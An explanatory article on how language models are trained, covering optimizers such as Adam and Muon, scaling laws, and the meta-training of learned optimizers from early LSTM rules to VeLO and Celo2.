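# Learned optimizers and continual learning in neural networks, and what they could add to scaling

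## How are neural networks trained today?

Learned optimizers and continual learning are two areas of research that would change how neural networks acquire their abilities. A learned optimizer is a small neural network that replaces a hand-written training rule and is itself trained on many example training runs. Continual learning means learning from a sequence of changing data or tasks while keeping earlier abilities. Engineers ordinarily use neither to build a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots and coding agents. They train the model with a short, human-designed formula, then stop training and release it.

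A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights to make these probabilities fit real text. The loss measures how poorly they fit. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all positions in the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 at that position, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6.

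The training program uses the gradient to determine which way to move each weight to lower the loss. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone rose slightly. Computing the whole list takes the same order of computation as computing the loss once, as Kingma and Ba (2014) point out in *Adam*. Otherwise, training billions of weights would be impractical. Each step uses only a batch, a sample that is small relative to the full dataset, so the gradient is a noisy estimate. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives a batch of about 34 million tokens and 450,000 pretraining steps for the largest model.

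### From gradient to weight change

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. Gradient descent is the simplest:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient on that step's batch, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Momentum smooths the path by accumulating past gradients in a running total $u_t$:

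$$u_t = \beta u_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, u_t$$

The constant $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade. Gradients that keep pointing in the same direction add up (to ten times a single gradient when $\beta = 0.9$), and gradients that keep reversing cancel. A remaining weakness is that every weight shares a single learning rate, although gradients differ greatly in size across the network. Ranganath (2026) stresses this weakness in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers for language models.

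Adam, the method of Kingma and Ba, gives each weight its own effective step. It keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - m_{t-1})$$

$$v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

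Each weight is updated separately. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are fading rates (0.9 and 0.999 by default), $\beta_1^t$ means $\beta_1$ to the power $t$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The terms with hats correct for the fact that both averages start at zero. After the first step, $m$ is only a tenth of the gradient and $v$ a thousandth of its square, and the corrections restore both to full size. The first update is therefore $\eta$ times the gradient divided by its own magnitude, so nearly every weight moves by the same distance $\eta$, however large or small its gradient. Later on, a weight whose gradient keeps its sign still moves by about $\eta$ per step. A weight whose gradient keeps changing sign hardly moves, because positive and negative gradients cancel in $m$ but not in $v$. Kingma and Ba loosely call the ratio of $\hat{m}$ to $\sqrt{\hat{v}}$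 a signal-to-noise ratio.

Most language models use a variant called AdamW, which adds weight decay, a slight shrinking of every weight at every step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay, which acts directly on the weights and so avoids Adam's division by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$. In the largest K2-Horizon model, the decay shrinks the weights by about one part in 100,000 per step. Ranganath still treats AdamW as the reference against which researchers judge new optimizers. Its main drawback is memory use. The two averages typically take eight bytes per weight, while the weight itself takes two in the 16-bit format common in training.

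Adam treats the weights as a long list of separate numbers, but most weights in a language model belong to matrices, rectangular tables that transform one vector into another. Muon, which Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Muon*, updates each matrix as a whole. For a weight matrix $W$ with gradient $G_t$ it computes

$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad O_t = \mathrm{orth}(M_t), \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, O_t$$

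where $\mu$ is the momentum constant and "orth" makes the momentum matrix roughly orthogonal. Any matrix factors as $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ contain perpendicular directions and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, the strengths with which $M$ acts along them. Muon sets all the nonzero strengths to 1, as Apte (2026) explains in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, and leaves $UV^\top$. An update with strengths 100, 10 and 1 thus becomes one with strengths 1, 1 and 1, and directions that the raw momentum would barely touch get a full share of the step.

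Computing that factorization exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, the Newton–Schulz iteration:

$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^\top)X + c\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

Each round changes a singular value $s$ into $as + bs^3 + cs^5$ and leaves the directions unchanged. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer DeepSeek runs eight rounds with coefficients that bring the values near 1 quickly, then two with $(a,b,c) = (2, -1.5, 0.5)$ to settle them at 1. Those last two rounds would take a value of 0.5 to 0.83 and then to 0.999.

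Muon applies only to matrices, and developers don't use it for all of them. DeepSeek, for example, keeps AdamW for the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, among other parts. Apte dates the move from AdamW to Muon as the main optimizer to 2025 and after. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a refinement that orthogonalizes each attention head's share of a matrix separately (attention heads are the units that let a model relate one token to others), and names GLM 5 and Kimi K3 as other models it helped. The switch is not complete, since the K2 Team trained all six of its models with AdamW. Muon is attractive because it trains models with less compute; *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites a doubling of compute efficiency over AdamW.

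People also choose the constants. The K2-Horizon team tried a range of learning rates on small models and found that the best value fell roughly as the inverse square root of the number of weights used per token. They extrapolated from this to the largest model, which uses about 24 billion of its roughly 375 billion weights per token. They also halved their planned batch size based on small trials. A training run on that scale is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so the formula and its constants have to be nearly right before it starts.

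### From pretraining to release

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the compute. The model starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token in text and code, using 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest K2-Horizon model and about 33 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It gets nearly all its knowledge and command of language from this stage. Much of the text is now generated by models, including roughly 10 trillion tokens of the K2 Team's pretraining corpus. The team then continues the same task on 1.9 trillion tokens of more selective data, in a shorter stage it calls mid-training. This stage also lengthens the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, from 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

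A pretrained model can continue text, but it does not reliably answer questions or carry out tasks. Developers train it to do so with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on demonstrations of the wanted behavior, still by predicting the next token. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, these are scored, and the optimizer raises the probability of those that scored well. The score can come from a program that runs unit tests or checks a numerical answer, or from a reward model, a separate network that predicts which of several answers human raters would prefer. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, writes the usual objective as the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty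 limits this drift because training on a narrow reward can damage abilities the model learned in pretraining.

The order and details vary. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five experts for its flagship model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following combined with knowing when to abstain. It then combined their weights into one model, which took a few minutes and kept most of the gains. A final round of fine-tuning fixed weaknesses found in testing, such as trouble with unfamiliar formats in the software that runs agents. Everything after mid-training took 13.3 days. DeepSeek fine-tuned its experts first, applied reinforcement learning to each, and then trained a single student model to match the experts' probabilities on text the student had written.

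The model stops learning when training ends. The developer tests it, compresses it to make it cheaper to run, and puts it on servers or publishes the weights. The model is now frozen, which means that every user gets the same weights and conversations don't change them. The developer can resume training later, but the result is a new release that needs its own data preparation and tests.

### What changes in use

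A frozen model still responds to new information, because its output depends on the prompt as well as the weights. It computes probabilities for the next token from the text in its context window, draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats. Servers store intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, in a cache that grows with the conversation and is separate from the weights. If a prompt contains a dozen sentences in an invented language with their translations, a capable model can often translate a thirteenth. Researchers use the term in-context learning for this kind of adaptation to examples or facts in the prompt without any change to the weights.

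What a model learns from text in its context window lasts only as long as the text stays there. Krishnamurthy distinguishes two kinds of loss that are easy to confuse. When early parts of a long conversation fall outside the context window, the model can no longer use them directly, but its weights are intact. Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training on something new changes the weights in a way that overwrites an old ability, so it cannot happen to a model whose weights are frozen.

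Developers extend in-context learning with external memory, which consists of notes, files or databases that an agent writes and later reads. Before the model answers, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. An agent that has worked on one company's software for six months may therefore have extensive notes and seem to know the company well. But its weights haven't changed, so without the notes it would have to start over.

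### Scaling, and what would count as a paradigm shift

Most of the planned improvement in language models comes from scaling: more weights, more data and more compute (the arithmetic spent on training), with the recipe largely unchanged. Developers can plan this way because the loss falls predictably, over many orders of magnitude, as *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) recounts. The usual formula is

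$$L = E + B \cdot C^{-a}$$

where $L$ is the loss on text held back from training, $C$ is compute, and $B$ and $a$ are positive constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. $E$ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, because natural text is partly unpredictable. The exponent $a$ is small. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), put it at about 0.054, in a version of the formula without the floor. On that figure ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 12%, and halving it would take nearly 400,000 times the compute. The law is an empirical fit to a range of experiments, with slopes that differ from one setting to another; *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating it as a universal theorem. It also predicts loss only, and says little about which abilities will appear at a given loss.

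Two parts of neural network training stay the same as the rest grows. The update rule is a few lines of hand-written algebra that work the same way from the first step to the last, and the network stops learning when it is released. Learned optimizers would replace the hand-written rule, and continual learning would let the network keep learning after release. Continuing to run the training program on each day's conversations is not a solution, mainly because training on new data can make the network forget what it learned earlier.

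Whether learned optimizers or continual learning would count as a paradigm shift depends on whether scaling could achieve the same gains. An improvement can be measured by its compute multiplier, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match its effect without it. If a better optimizer has a multiplier of 2 at every size, the loss becomes $E + B(2C)^{-a}$, which is the same curve shifted sideways, and a developer with the old optimizer can catch up by using twice as much compute. Such an optimizer would save leading laboratories a great deal of money, but they could already get the same gain by buying more compute.

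An improvement that raised the exponent would be different. If the new curve is $E + B' C^{-a'}$, with $B'$ its own constant and $a'$ larger than $a$, setting it equal to $E + B(kC)^{-a}$ gives the multiplier

$$k = \left(\frac{B}{B'}\right)^{1/a} C^{\,a'/a-1}$$

which grows with compute. Raising the exponent from 0.05 to 0.06, for example, would make the multiplier four times larger with every thousandfold increase in compute, and the old recipe would fall further behind at each new size. Such changes seem to be rare. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) cites recent findings that most proposed changes to models and optimizers shift the error without changing the exponent. A multiplier from a single small model cannot settle the matter, since the two cases look alike until someone measures at several sizes.

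A new ability would also count as a paradigm shift if existing training methods could not produce it with more compute on a similar budget. This is the best argument for continual learning, because pretraining cannot include what happens after release. But the fair comparison is with a frozen model that has a long context window, good notes and the same budget. If that system does the job equally well, learning in the weights adds convenience and perhaps a saving, but not a paradigm shift.

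## How does a learned optimizer work?

A learned optimizer replaces Adam in the training program, and the rest of the program stays the same. It contains a small neural network whose weights, $\phi$, are far fewer than the weights of the model being trained, $\theta$. An earlier process called meta-training adjusts $\phi$ according to how well models perform when trained with the optimizer. After meta-training, $\phi$ stays fixed, and engineers can use the optimizer on a new model much as they would use Adam. A learned optimizer is different from a mesa-optimizer, which *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines as a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal.

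### One step of the rule

The usual baseline design comes from *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2022). Its network has two hidden layers of four units each and only 197 adjustable numbers (apparently 190 in the network proper, plus seven that set how fast its running averages fade). The same network runs separately for each weight of the model being trained, so for a model with a billion weights it runs a billion times per step, each time on different inputs.

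The network takes 39 inputs for each weight, including the weight's current value, its gradient, three momentum averages that fade at different speeds, and an average of the squared gradient like the one in Adam. A gap between the fast and slow momentum averages indicates that the gradient has changed recently. Other inputs average the squared gradient over a whole row or column of the weight matrix. This takes very little memory because a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million weights but only 8,192 rows and columns. Some inputs combine others, such as momentum divided by the root of the squared-gradient average, which is essentially Adam's step before the learning rate. The last eleven inputs track the step number $t$ through $\tanh(t/x)$, with $x$ ranging from 1 to 100,000, so each rises from 0 toward 1 at a different speed. They allow the network to make smaller changes late in training,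 as a human-designed schedule would.

Before the network runs, the program divides each input except the clock by its typical size across the weight's matrix. These inputs therefore describe a weight relative to the others in its matrix, and multiplying the loss by a thousand would barely change them.

The network returns two numbers, a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$ (not the same as Adam's average $m_t$), and the program changes the weight by

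$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \lambda_1\, d\, e^{\lambda_2 m}, \qquad \lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 0.001$$

The exponential is always positive, so only $d$ determines whether the weight goes up or down. The exponential lets the network cover the range of useful step sizes, which differ by factors of ten or more. The constant $\lambda_1$ keeps the steps of a freshly initialized network small. An earlier version without such scaling made steps of around 1, far larger than those of any known optimizer. Because $\lambda_2$ is also small, $m$ has to reach about 693 to double the step, so $m$ hardly matters at first. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports a lower loss on a small language model with $d$ alone, so $m$ may not be needed at all.

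To approximate Adam, this network only has to pass its Adam-like input through as $d$ and hold $m$ constant. Meta-training searches for a better rule among similar ones.

The network adds memory and computation to each training step. It needs four running averages per weight, while Adam needs two. Metz and colleagues found that each step took 1.39 times as long as with plain gradient descent for an image model of about 26 million weights. For a language model of 43 million weights, the factor was 1.45 with 4,096 bytes of text per batch and 2.39 with 1,024. The optimizer does the same amount of work per weight at any batch size, while computing the gradient takes longer with larger batches, so the extra time should be minor at the batch sizes used for large language models. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026)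 replaces the per-weight network with one that picks coefficients for stored gradient averages, with each coefficient shared by a group of weights.

### What meta-training minimizes

Meta-training needs a collection of example training runs, called tasks. A task $\tau$ consists of a network with its starting weights, a dataset and a loss. The usual objective, in the form given by Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, is

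$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal D}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N} L_n(\theta_n;\phi,\tau)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the distribution from which the program draws tasks, $\theta_n$ is the weights after $n$ steps with the rule $\phi$, and $L_n$ is the loss at that point. The $N$ steps form an unroll, the run of consecutive inner training steps over which meta-training evaluates the rule. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks. The best $\phi$ minimizes the sum of the losses over the whole unroll, averaged over tasks.

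Summing all the losses rewards fast progress as well as a low final loss. It is also practical, because if only the final loss counted, earlier parts of the run would provide no information about the rule (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016, *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*).

The designer can also choose which loss to count. A rule meta-trained on the training loss may reduce that loss quickly and still produce a model that does poorly on new data. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, saw this happen, and got a lower test loss when they meta-trained on held-out data instead. Adam's formula has no place for such a preference. (The outer process that adjusts $\phi$ needs an optimizer of its own, and it is usually Adam.)

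### An example that can be solved by hand

Suppose the rule has one adjustable number, the step size $a$, and the model has one weight $w$, which starts at 1. The loss is $\tfrac12 hw^2$, where $h$ sets how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum at $w=0$. Meta-training tasks have $h=1$ or $h=3$ with equal probability, and the unroll is one step long.

The gradient is $hw$, so one step takes $w$ from 1 to $1-ah$. The average loss over the two tasks is then

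$$L(a) = \tfrac14(1-a)^2 + \tfrac34(1-3a)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $a = 5/14$, or about 0.357. This lies between the step sizes that would solve each task in one step, which are 1 for the first and 1/3 for the second. It is closer to 1/3 because the second task is steeper and counts for more. With $a = 5/14$, the average loss drops from 1 to 0.107 in a single step.

On a new task with $h=10$, the same rule sends $w$ from 1 to $-2.57$, and the loss rises from 5 to about 33. Each step multiplies the loss by 6.6, so after ten steps it is about 800 million. A step size of 0.1 would have solved this task in one step, and any step size above 0.2 makes the loss diverge. Longer meta-training on the first two tasks would not help, because $a$ is already the best possible value for them.

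The rescaled inputs of a real learned optimizer would prevent this failure. If the rule divided the gradient by its own size, $h$ would drop out, and a step of 1 would solve all three tasks. But this works only because the minimum is always at a distance of 1 from the start. On a task that starts at $w=10$, the first step would cover only a tenth of the distance. A better choice of inputs removes one dependence on the meta-training tasks but can leave or create another. This is why the central difficulty of the field is meta-generalization, which is how well a learned rule works on models, data and run lengths unlike those of its meta-training. Adam's designers also had particular problems in mind, but Adam has only a handful of constants to fit to them.

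### Why differentiating through an unroll fails

With a real network nobody can find the best $\phi$ by hand, so meta-training has to move toward it step by step. The obvious way is to treat the whole unroll as one long calculation and compute the gradient of its total loss with respect to $\phi$, called the meta-gradient. This takes a lot of memory, since the program must keep the intermediate results of every inner step. The worse problem is the meta-gradient itself. For plain gradient descent with a step size $a$, Metz and colleagues derived the following expression in 2018 for the effect of $a$ on the loss $\ell$ after $T$ steps:

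$$\frac{d\ell(w_T)}{da} = -\,g_T^{\top}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\left(\prod_{j=i+1}^{T-1}(I-aH_j)\right)g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient at step $i$, $H_j$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at step $j$ (the counterpart of $h$), and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each term of the sum gives the effect of one step. A slightly larger $a$ changes step $i$, and every later step multiplies that change by its own factor $I-aH_j$.

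A product of many such factors usually becomes very small or very large. In the one-weight example, the factor is $1-ah$. With $a=5/14$ and ten steps, the factors shrink the derivative of the final loss to about $-0.002$ on the task with $h=1$ and increase it to about 62 billion on the task with $h=10$. The second task would therefore almost entirely determine the average derivative over the two tasks.

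Clipping the large values is not enough, because a small change in the rule can change the loss abruptly. The same paper gives the example of gradient descent with momentum on the loss $(w-4)(w-3)w^2$, which has a shallow minimum at $w=0$ and a deeper one near 3.5. With low momentum the weight settles in the shallow minimum, but with slightly more it reaches the deeper one. The final loss therefore jumps at some value of the momentum constant, and the derivative on either side does not reveal the jump. Real networks behave in a similar way. In the paper's experiment with a small network, training runs using Adam at learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484 drifted far apart within 40 steps, even with all randomness held fixed.

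### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies estimate the meta-gradient without differentiating through the unroll. The program adds random noise to $\phi$, trains a network with the altered rule and records the loss. It does the same with the opposite noise, and repeats this for many pairs:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\epsilon_i\,\big[L(\phi+\epsilon_i)-L(\phi-\epsilon_i)\big]$$

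$L$ is now the total loss of an unroll, $P$ the number of pairs, and $\epsilon_i$ a list of random numbers, one for each entry of $\phi$, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If adding $\epsilon_i$ gives a lower loss than subtracting it, the bracket is negative, and the next update moves $\phi$ in the direction of $\epsilon_i$. Subtracting one loss from the other removes whatever the two runs have in common, which makes the estimate much less noisy. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ turns the result into a slope.

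In the step-size example with $a=0.2$ and noise of plus or minus 0.1, the average loss is 0.13 at $a=0.3$ and 0.57 at $a=0.1$. With $\sigma=0.1$, the formula gives $0.1\times(0.13-0.57)/0.02=-2.2$, which is also the exact derivative at $a=0.2$. The update would raise $a$ toward 5/14.

On a less regular loss, the estimate is the slope at $\phi$ of a blurred loss, averaged over a small cloud of rules around $\phi$. The blurring helps by turning cliffs into gentle slopes, but the estimate is noisy. One random direction gives little information about a thousand separate entries, which is a good reason to keep the optimizer's network tiny. In 2018 Metz and colleagues averaged this estimate with the directly computed derivative, giving more weight to whichever varied less. The direct derivative's variance was about five orders of magnitude lower than the estimate's early in meta-training, but about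 twenty orders of magnitude higher by the end.

### Persistent evolution strategies

Running a full unroll of thousands of steps for each update of $\phi$ is slow. Updating after short segments of the unroll is faster, but it biases the gradient estimates from ordinary evolution strategies. These methods treat the network's state at the start of each segment as fixed, even though the learned rule produced it. They therefore miss any effect of the rule that appears only in a later segment, and meta-training favors rules that make quick gains.

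The step-size example shows how much this can matter in the extreme case where only one step is considered. The best value of $a$ is 0.357 if the loss is measured after one step, but about 0.49 if it is measured after ten. After ten steps, a run with 0.357 has a loss nearly 70 times as high as a run with 0.49. Metz and colleagues found a similar problem in an experiment where they meta-trained Adam's learning rate, starting close to the best value. With short segments, the rate moved away from that value and the results got worse. The summed meta-gradients from the segments tended to point in the opposite direction from the true meta-gradient.

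Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, removed this bias with a small change to the algorithm. Their estimator for segment number $k$ is

$$\hat g_k = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\xi_k^{(i)}\sum_{n=1}^{R}\big[L_n(\phi+\epsilon^{(i,k)})-L_n(\phi-\epsilon^{(i,k)})\big], \qquad \xi_k^{(i)}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\epsilon^{(i,j)}$$

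The inner sum runs over the $R$ steps of the segment. Each pair $i$ consists of two training runs, one with the noise added to the rule and one with it subtracted. Both runs continue from segment to segment, each with its own weights and running averages, and the pair draws fresh noise $\epsilon^{(i,k)}$ for each segment. The program multiplies the difference in loss by $\xi_k^{(i)}$, the sum of all the noise the pair has received since the start of the unroll, whereas ordinary evolution strategies would use only the latest noise.

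To see why this works, suppose each segment has its own copy of the rule. The copies are identical, so the full meta-gradient is the sum of the gradients for each copy. Applying evolution strategies to all the copies at once means multiplying each segment's loss by the summed noise of every segment, past and future. The loss in segment $k$ cannot depend on noise drawn later, so the future terms average to zero and can be left out. This leaves the noise from segments 1 to $k$, which sums to $\xi_k$. The estimate therefore still includes delayed effects, such as noise in the third segment leading to a better network in the tenth.

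Vicol and colleagues tested the persistent method on a learned optimizer, a small per-weight network that they meta-trained to train an image classifier for 1,000 steps. They cut each unroll into four-step segments, which allows 250 updates of $\phi$ per unroll. The persistent method reached lower losses than ordinary evolution strategies on the same segments, and its results varied less between random starts.

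The estimator is unbiased only for the blurred loss, and only if $\phi$ stays the same throughout the unroll. In practice $\phi$ changes after every segment, so the current weights partly reflect older versions of the rule, and the updates to $\phi$ must be small to limit this error. The running total also gets noisier as the unroll goes on. In a test on a small text model, the variance of the estimate first fell as the researchers cut a sequence into more pieces, then rose in proportion to the number of pieces. The method still became standard. Metz and colleagues used it for the 2022 network with unrolls of 2,000 steps in segments of 20, and Moudgil and colleagues used it with unrolls of 100 to 2,000 steps in segments of 50.

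### The early learned optimizers

Researchers proposed learning the update rule in the early 1990s, but the present line of work starts with Andrychowicz and colleagues. Their rule was an LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next, so it could learn its own substitute for momentum. They applied one copy to each weight and meta-trained it by differentiating through unrolls of 20 steps. The main task was to train a network with a single layer of 20 units to classify handwritten digits. The LSTM beat Adam and other standard rules on this task, even though each had a tuned learning rate, and it stayed ahead when a run lasted 200 steps instead of the 100 used in meta-training. It also worked on networks with twice as many units or a second layer. It failed on networks that used a ReLU instead of a sigmoid as the activation function, the simple curve that each unit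 applies to its input.

In *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (2017), Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues tried to get around this with more varied tasks. They meta-trained on small mathematical problems with difficulties such as noisy gradients, long curved valleys and badly scaled variables, but included no neural networks. Their optimizer had three levels, with a small network for each weight, a larger one for each matrix and another for the whole model. They also built in several ideas from hand-designed rules, including momentum on several timescales and the separation of direction from step length. The optimizer trained two large image classifiers about as well as tuned standard optimizers for the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps, then stopped making progress. On one of them the loss stuck at about 6.5, compared with 6.9 for guessing evenly among the thousand classes.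 With the paper's settings, the unrolls in meta-training averaged about 13,000 steps, so the optimizer may have stalled because it had little experience of longer runs.

The 2018 work on pathologies narrowed the goal instead. Metz and colleagues replaced the memory network with a plain one with 32 hidden units, and meta-trained it to train one kind of small image classifier for 10,000 steps. On most of 100 new datasets, it beat a version of Adam with eight tuned settings. It was also faster in wall-clock time, which they believed no earlier learned optimizer had achieved. The 197-number network of 2022 is a smaller network based on this design. It still trained faster per step than the best hand-designed rule on the two tasks it was meta-trained on, but on the smaller task its overhead canceled the gain in wall-clock time.

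Shrinking the network did not make learned optimizers work well on new tasks. In 2022, Metz and colleagues meta-trained several designs on one small image task and found that they generally transferred poorly to others. In one pair of runs, the optimizer at first improved on both its meta-training task and a different one, and did better than the hand-designed rules on both. With more meta-training, it kept improving on the first task but got worse on the second. Success on new tasks also depended more on details of the meta-training run than on the design of the network. Hand-designed rules can have a similar problem. When the researchers tuned the settings of an Adam variant on one task, more tuning eventually hurt its results on two of four others.

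Meta-training on the intended task would avoid the problem, but it isn't feasible for a large language model. Each update of $\phi$ needs many inner training runs, or at least segments of them, so the tasks have to be tiny. To pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model, a rule meta-trained on 2,000-step unrolls would have to keep working for 225 times as many steps, on a network millions of times larger than any it was meta-trained on.

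## Do learned optimizers hold up on large models?

The best learned optimizers of 2026 roughly match or slightly outperform Muon on language models of around 100 million parameters, but Muon is ahead at 1.3 billion. Meta-training has to use small networks, so a learned optimizer works on a large model only if its rule generalizes to models much larger than those it was trained on. Researchers first tried to achieve this by meta-training on an enormous range of small tasks, and later by leaving fewer decisions to the learned network.

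### VeLO and the limits of more meta-training

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used about 4,000 TPU-months to train a single general-purpose optimizer (TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks). Training ran on 1,000 to 4,000 chips for about four weeks. The researchers generated tasks by randomly combining network types, datasets, losses and sizes, and sampled quick tasks more often than slow ones to save compute.

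VeLO computes each weight's update with a tiny network like the 197-number one. A larger network, an LSTM with 512 units, generates the tiny network's weights separately for each matrix. This adds capacity with little extra computation, since a model has far fewer matrices than weights. The LSTM also receives the training loss and the fraction of the run completed, so the user only has to enter the planned number of steps. Metz and colleagues minimized the final loss instead of the usual sum of losses because they thought it mattered more to users. They therefore ran every example to the end instead of in segments.

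VeLO was tested on 83 small tasks, each of which one chip could finish within an hour. On about half of them, Adam with a tuned learning rate needed more than four times as many steps as VeLO to reach the same final training loss. A harder test compared VeLO with an Adam variant that had a learning-rate schedule, trying 1,000 combinations of the variant's settings on each task. A single VeLO run beat the best of these on more than 85% of the tasks.

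VeLO did poorly on larger models. On image models, it started to fall behind a heavily tuned Adam at about 300 million parameters and was clearly worse at 650 million. When VeLO was used to train a language model of 8 billion parameters, training was unstable, and the model did worse at the same number of steps than one trained with an untuned Adafactor (a memory-saving relative of Adam) on batches a quarter of the size. Metz and colleagues put VeLO's limit at about 500 million parameters, and Moudgil and colleagues put it at 600 million. Few of its meta-training tasks used models even 5% of that size. VeLO also got worse as runs approached and passed 200,000 steps, the length of the longest runs in its meta-training.

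VeLO also failed when it took over a partly trained network. It had only ever started from random weights, and the loss jumped at once. This matters for continual learning because a model that kept learning after release would always continue from trained weights.

An independent test was less favorable even at moderate sizes. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) found that, on four standard workloads, VeLO was sensitive to the planned number of steps and did not consistently find better solutions or reduce the training loss faster than competing optimizers. VeLO did slightly better than Adam in a later comparison. In *PyLO*, Janson, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of 355 million parameters on 10 billion tokens and got a final loss of 2.89 with VeLO and 2.91 with Adam. VeLO therefore seems competitive below its size limit, but its large speedups on the 83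 tasks are a poor predictor of its performance elsewhere.

### Celo2 and a smaller role for the learned network

Two later projects used less compute. μLO, which Thérien and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines a small per-weight network with μP, a set of scaling rules that keep the best learning rate roughly constant as a network gets wider. This helps with larger networks but not with longer runs. When Janson and colleagues used μLO on an image model, training diverged after 65,000 of 150,000 steps, which they attribute to μLO's meta-training runs being only 1,000 steps long. Celo (2025) cut meta-training to 24 GPU-hours. It still learned its own schedule of step sizes, and Moudgil and colleagues, some of whom had built Celo, blame the learned schedule for its failure on large tasks.

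Their next optimizer, Celo2, requires the user to set the step size. Meta-training it took 4.5 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 2.9 million TPU-hours for VeLO. Meta-training used only four kinds of image classification (digits, clothing, everyday objects and house numbers), with the images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. To vary the tasks, the program multiplied each network's starting weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000.

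For a weight matrix $W$, one step of Celo2 is

$$D_t = \mathrm{orth}\big(f_\phi(F_t)\big), \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t\,\frac{D_t}{\mathrm{rms}(D_t)} - \eta_t\lambda W_t$$

The learned network $f_\phi$ takes inputs $F_t$, such as gradients and their running averages. It has two hidden layers of eight units and returns one number per weight, forming a matrix of the same shape as $W$. The function "orth" is Muon's orthogonalization, and "rms" is the root mean square of the entries. The learning rate $\eta_t$ follows a hand-designed schedule, warming up briefly to a peak that the user chooses and then decaying to zero. As is common with Muon, AdamW updates the token tables and the weights that aren't in matrices.

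The learned network controls only the directions in which a weight matrix moves. Doubling the network's output changes nothing, because later operations remove the overall size. Orthogonalization also sets all the update's singular values to about 1, so the root mean square of its entries depends only on the matrix's shape (about 0.011 for a 2,048 by 8,192 matrix).

Moudgil and colleagues made these choices mainly for stability, because they hope developers will eventually use such optimizers to train large models. Normalizing the output prevents the network from learning step sizes that suit only its meta-training tasks. They left a general learned schedule to future work.

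Celo2 transfers very well to large models. It trained a language model of 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks it was meta-trained on, to a lower loss than AdamW or VeLO did. This run used ten tokens per parameter, half the usual ratio, because compute was limited. On an image model trained for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest unroll in meta-training, Celo2 reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half the steps. It also matched AdamW at training networks to play Atari games, where VeLO stalled.

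Part of Celo2's lead over AdamW may come from a different decay rate for the running average of squared gradients. Celo2 uses 0.95, which worked best in tests on a small language model, while the AdamW runs used Adam's default of 0.999.

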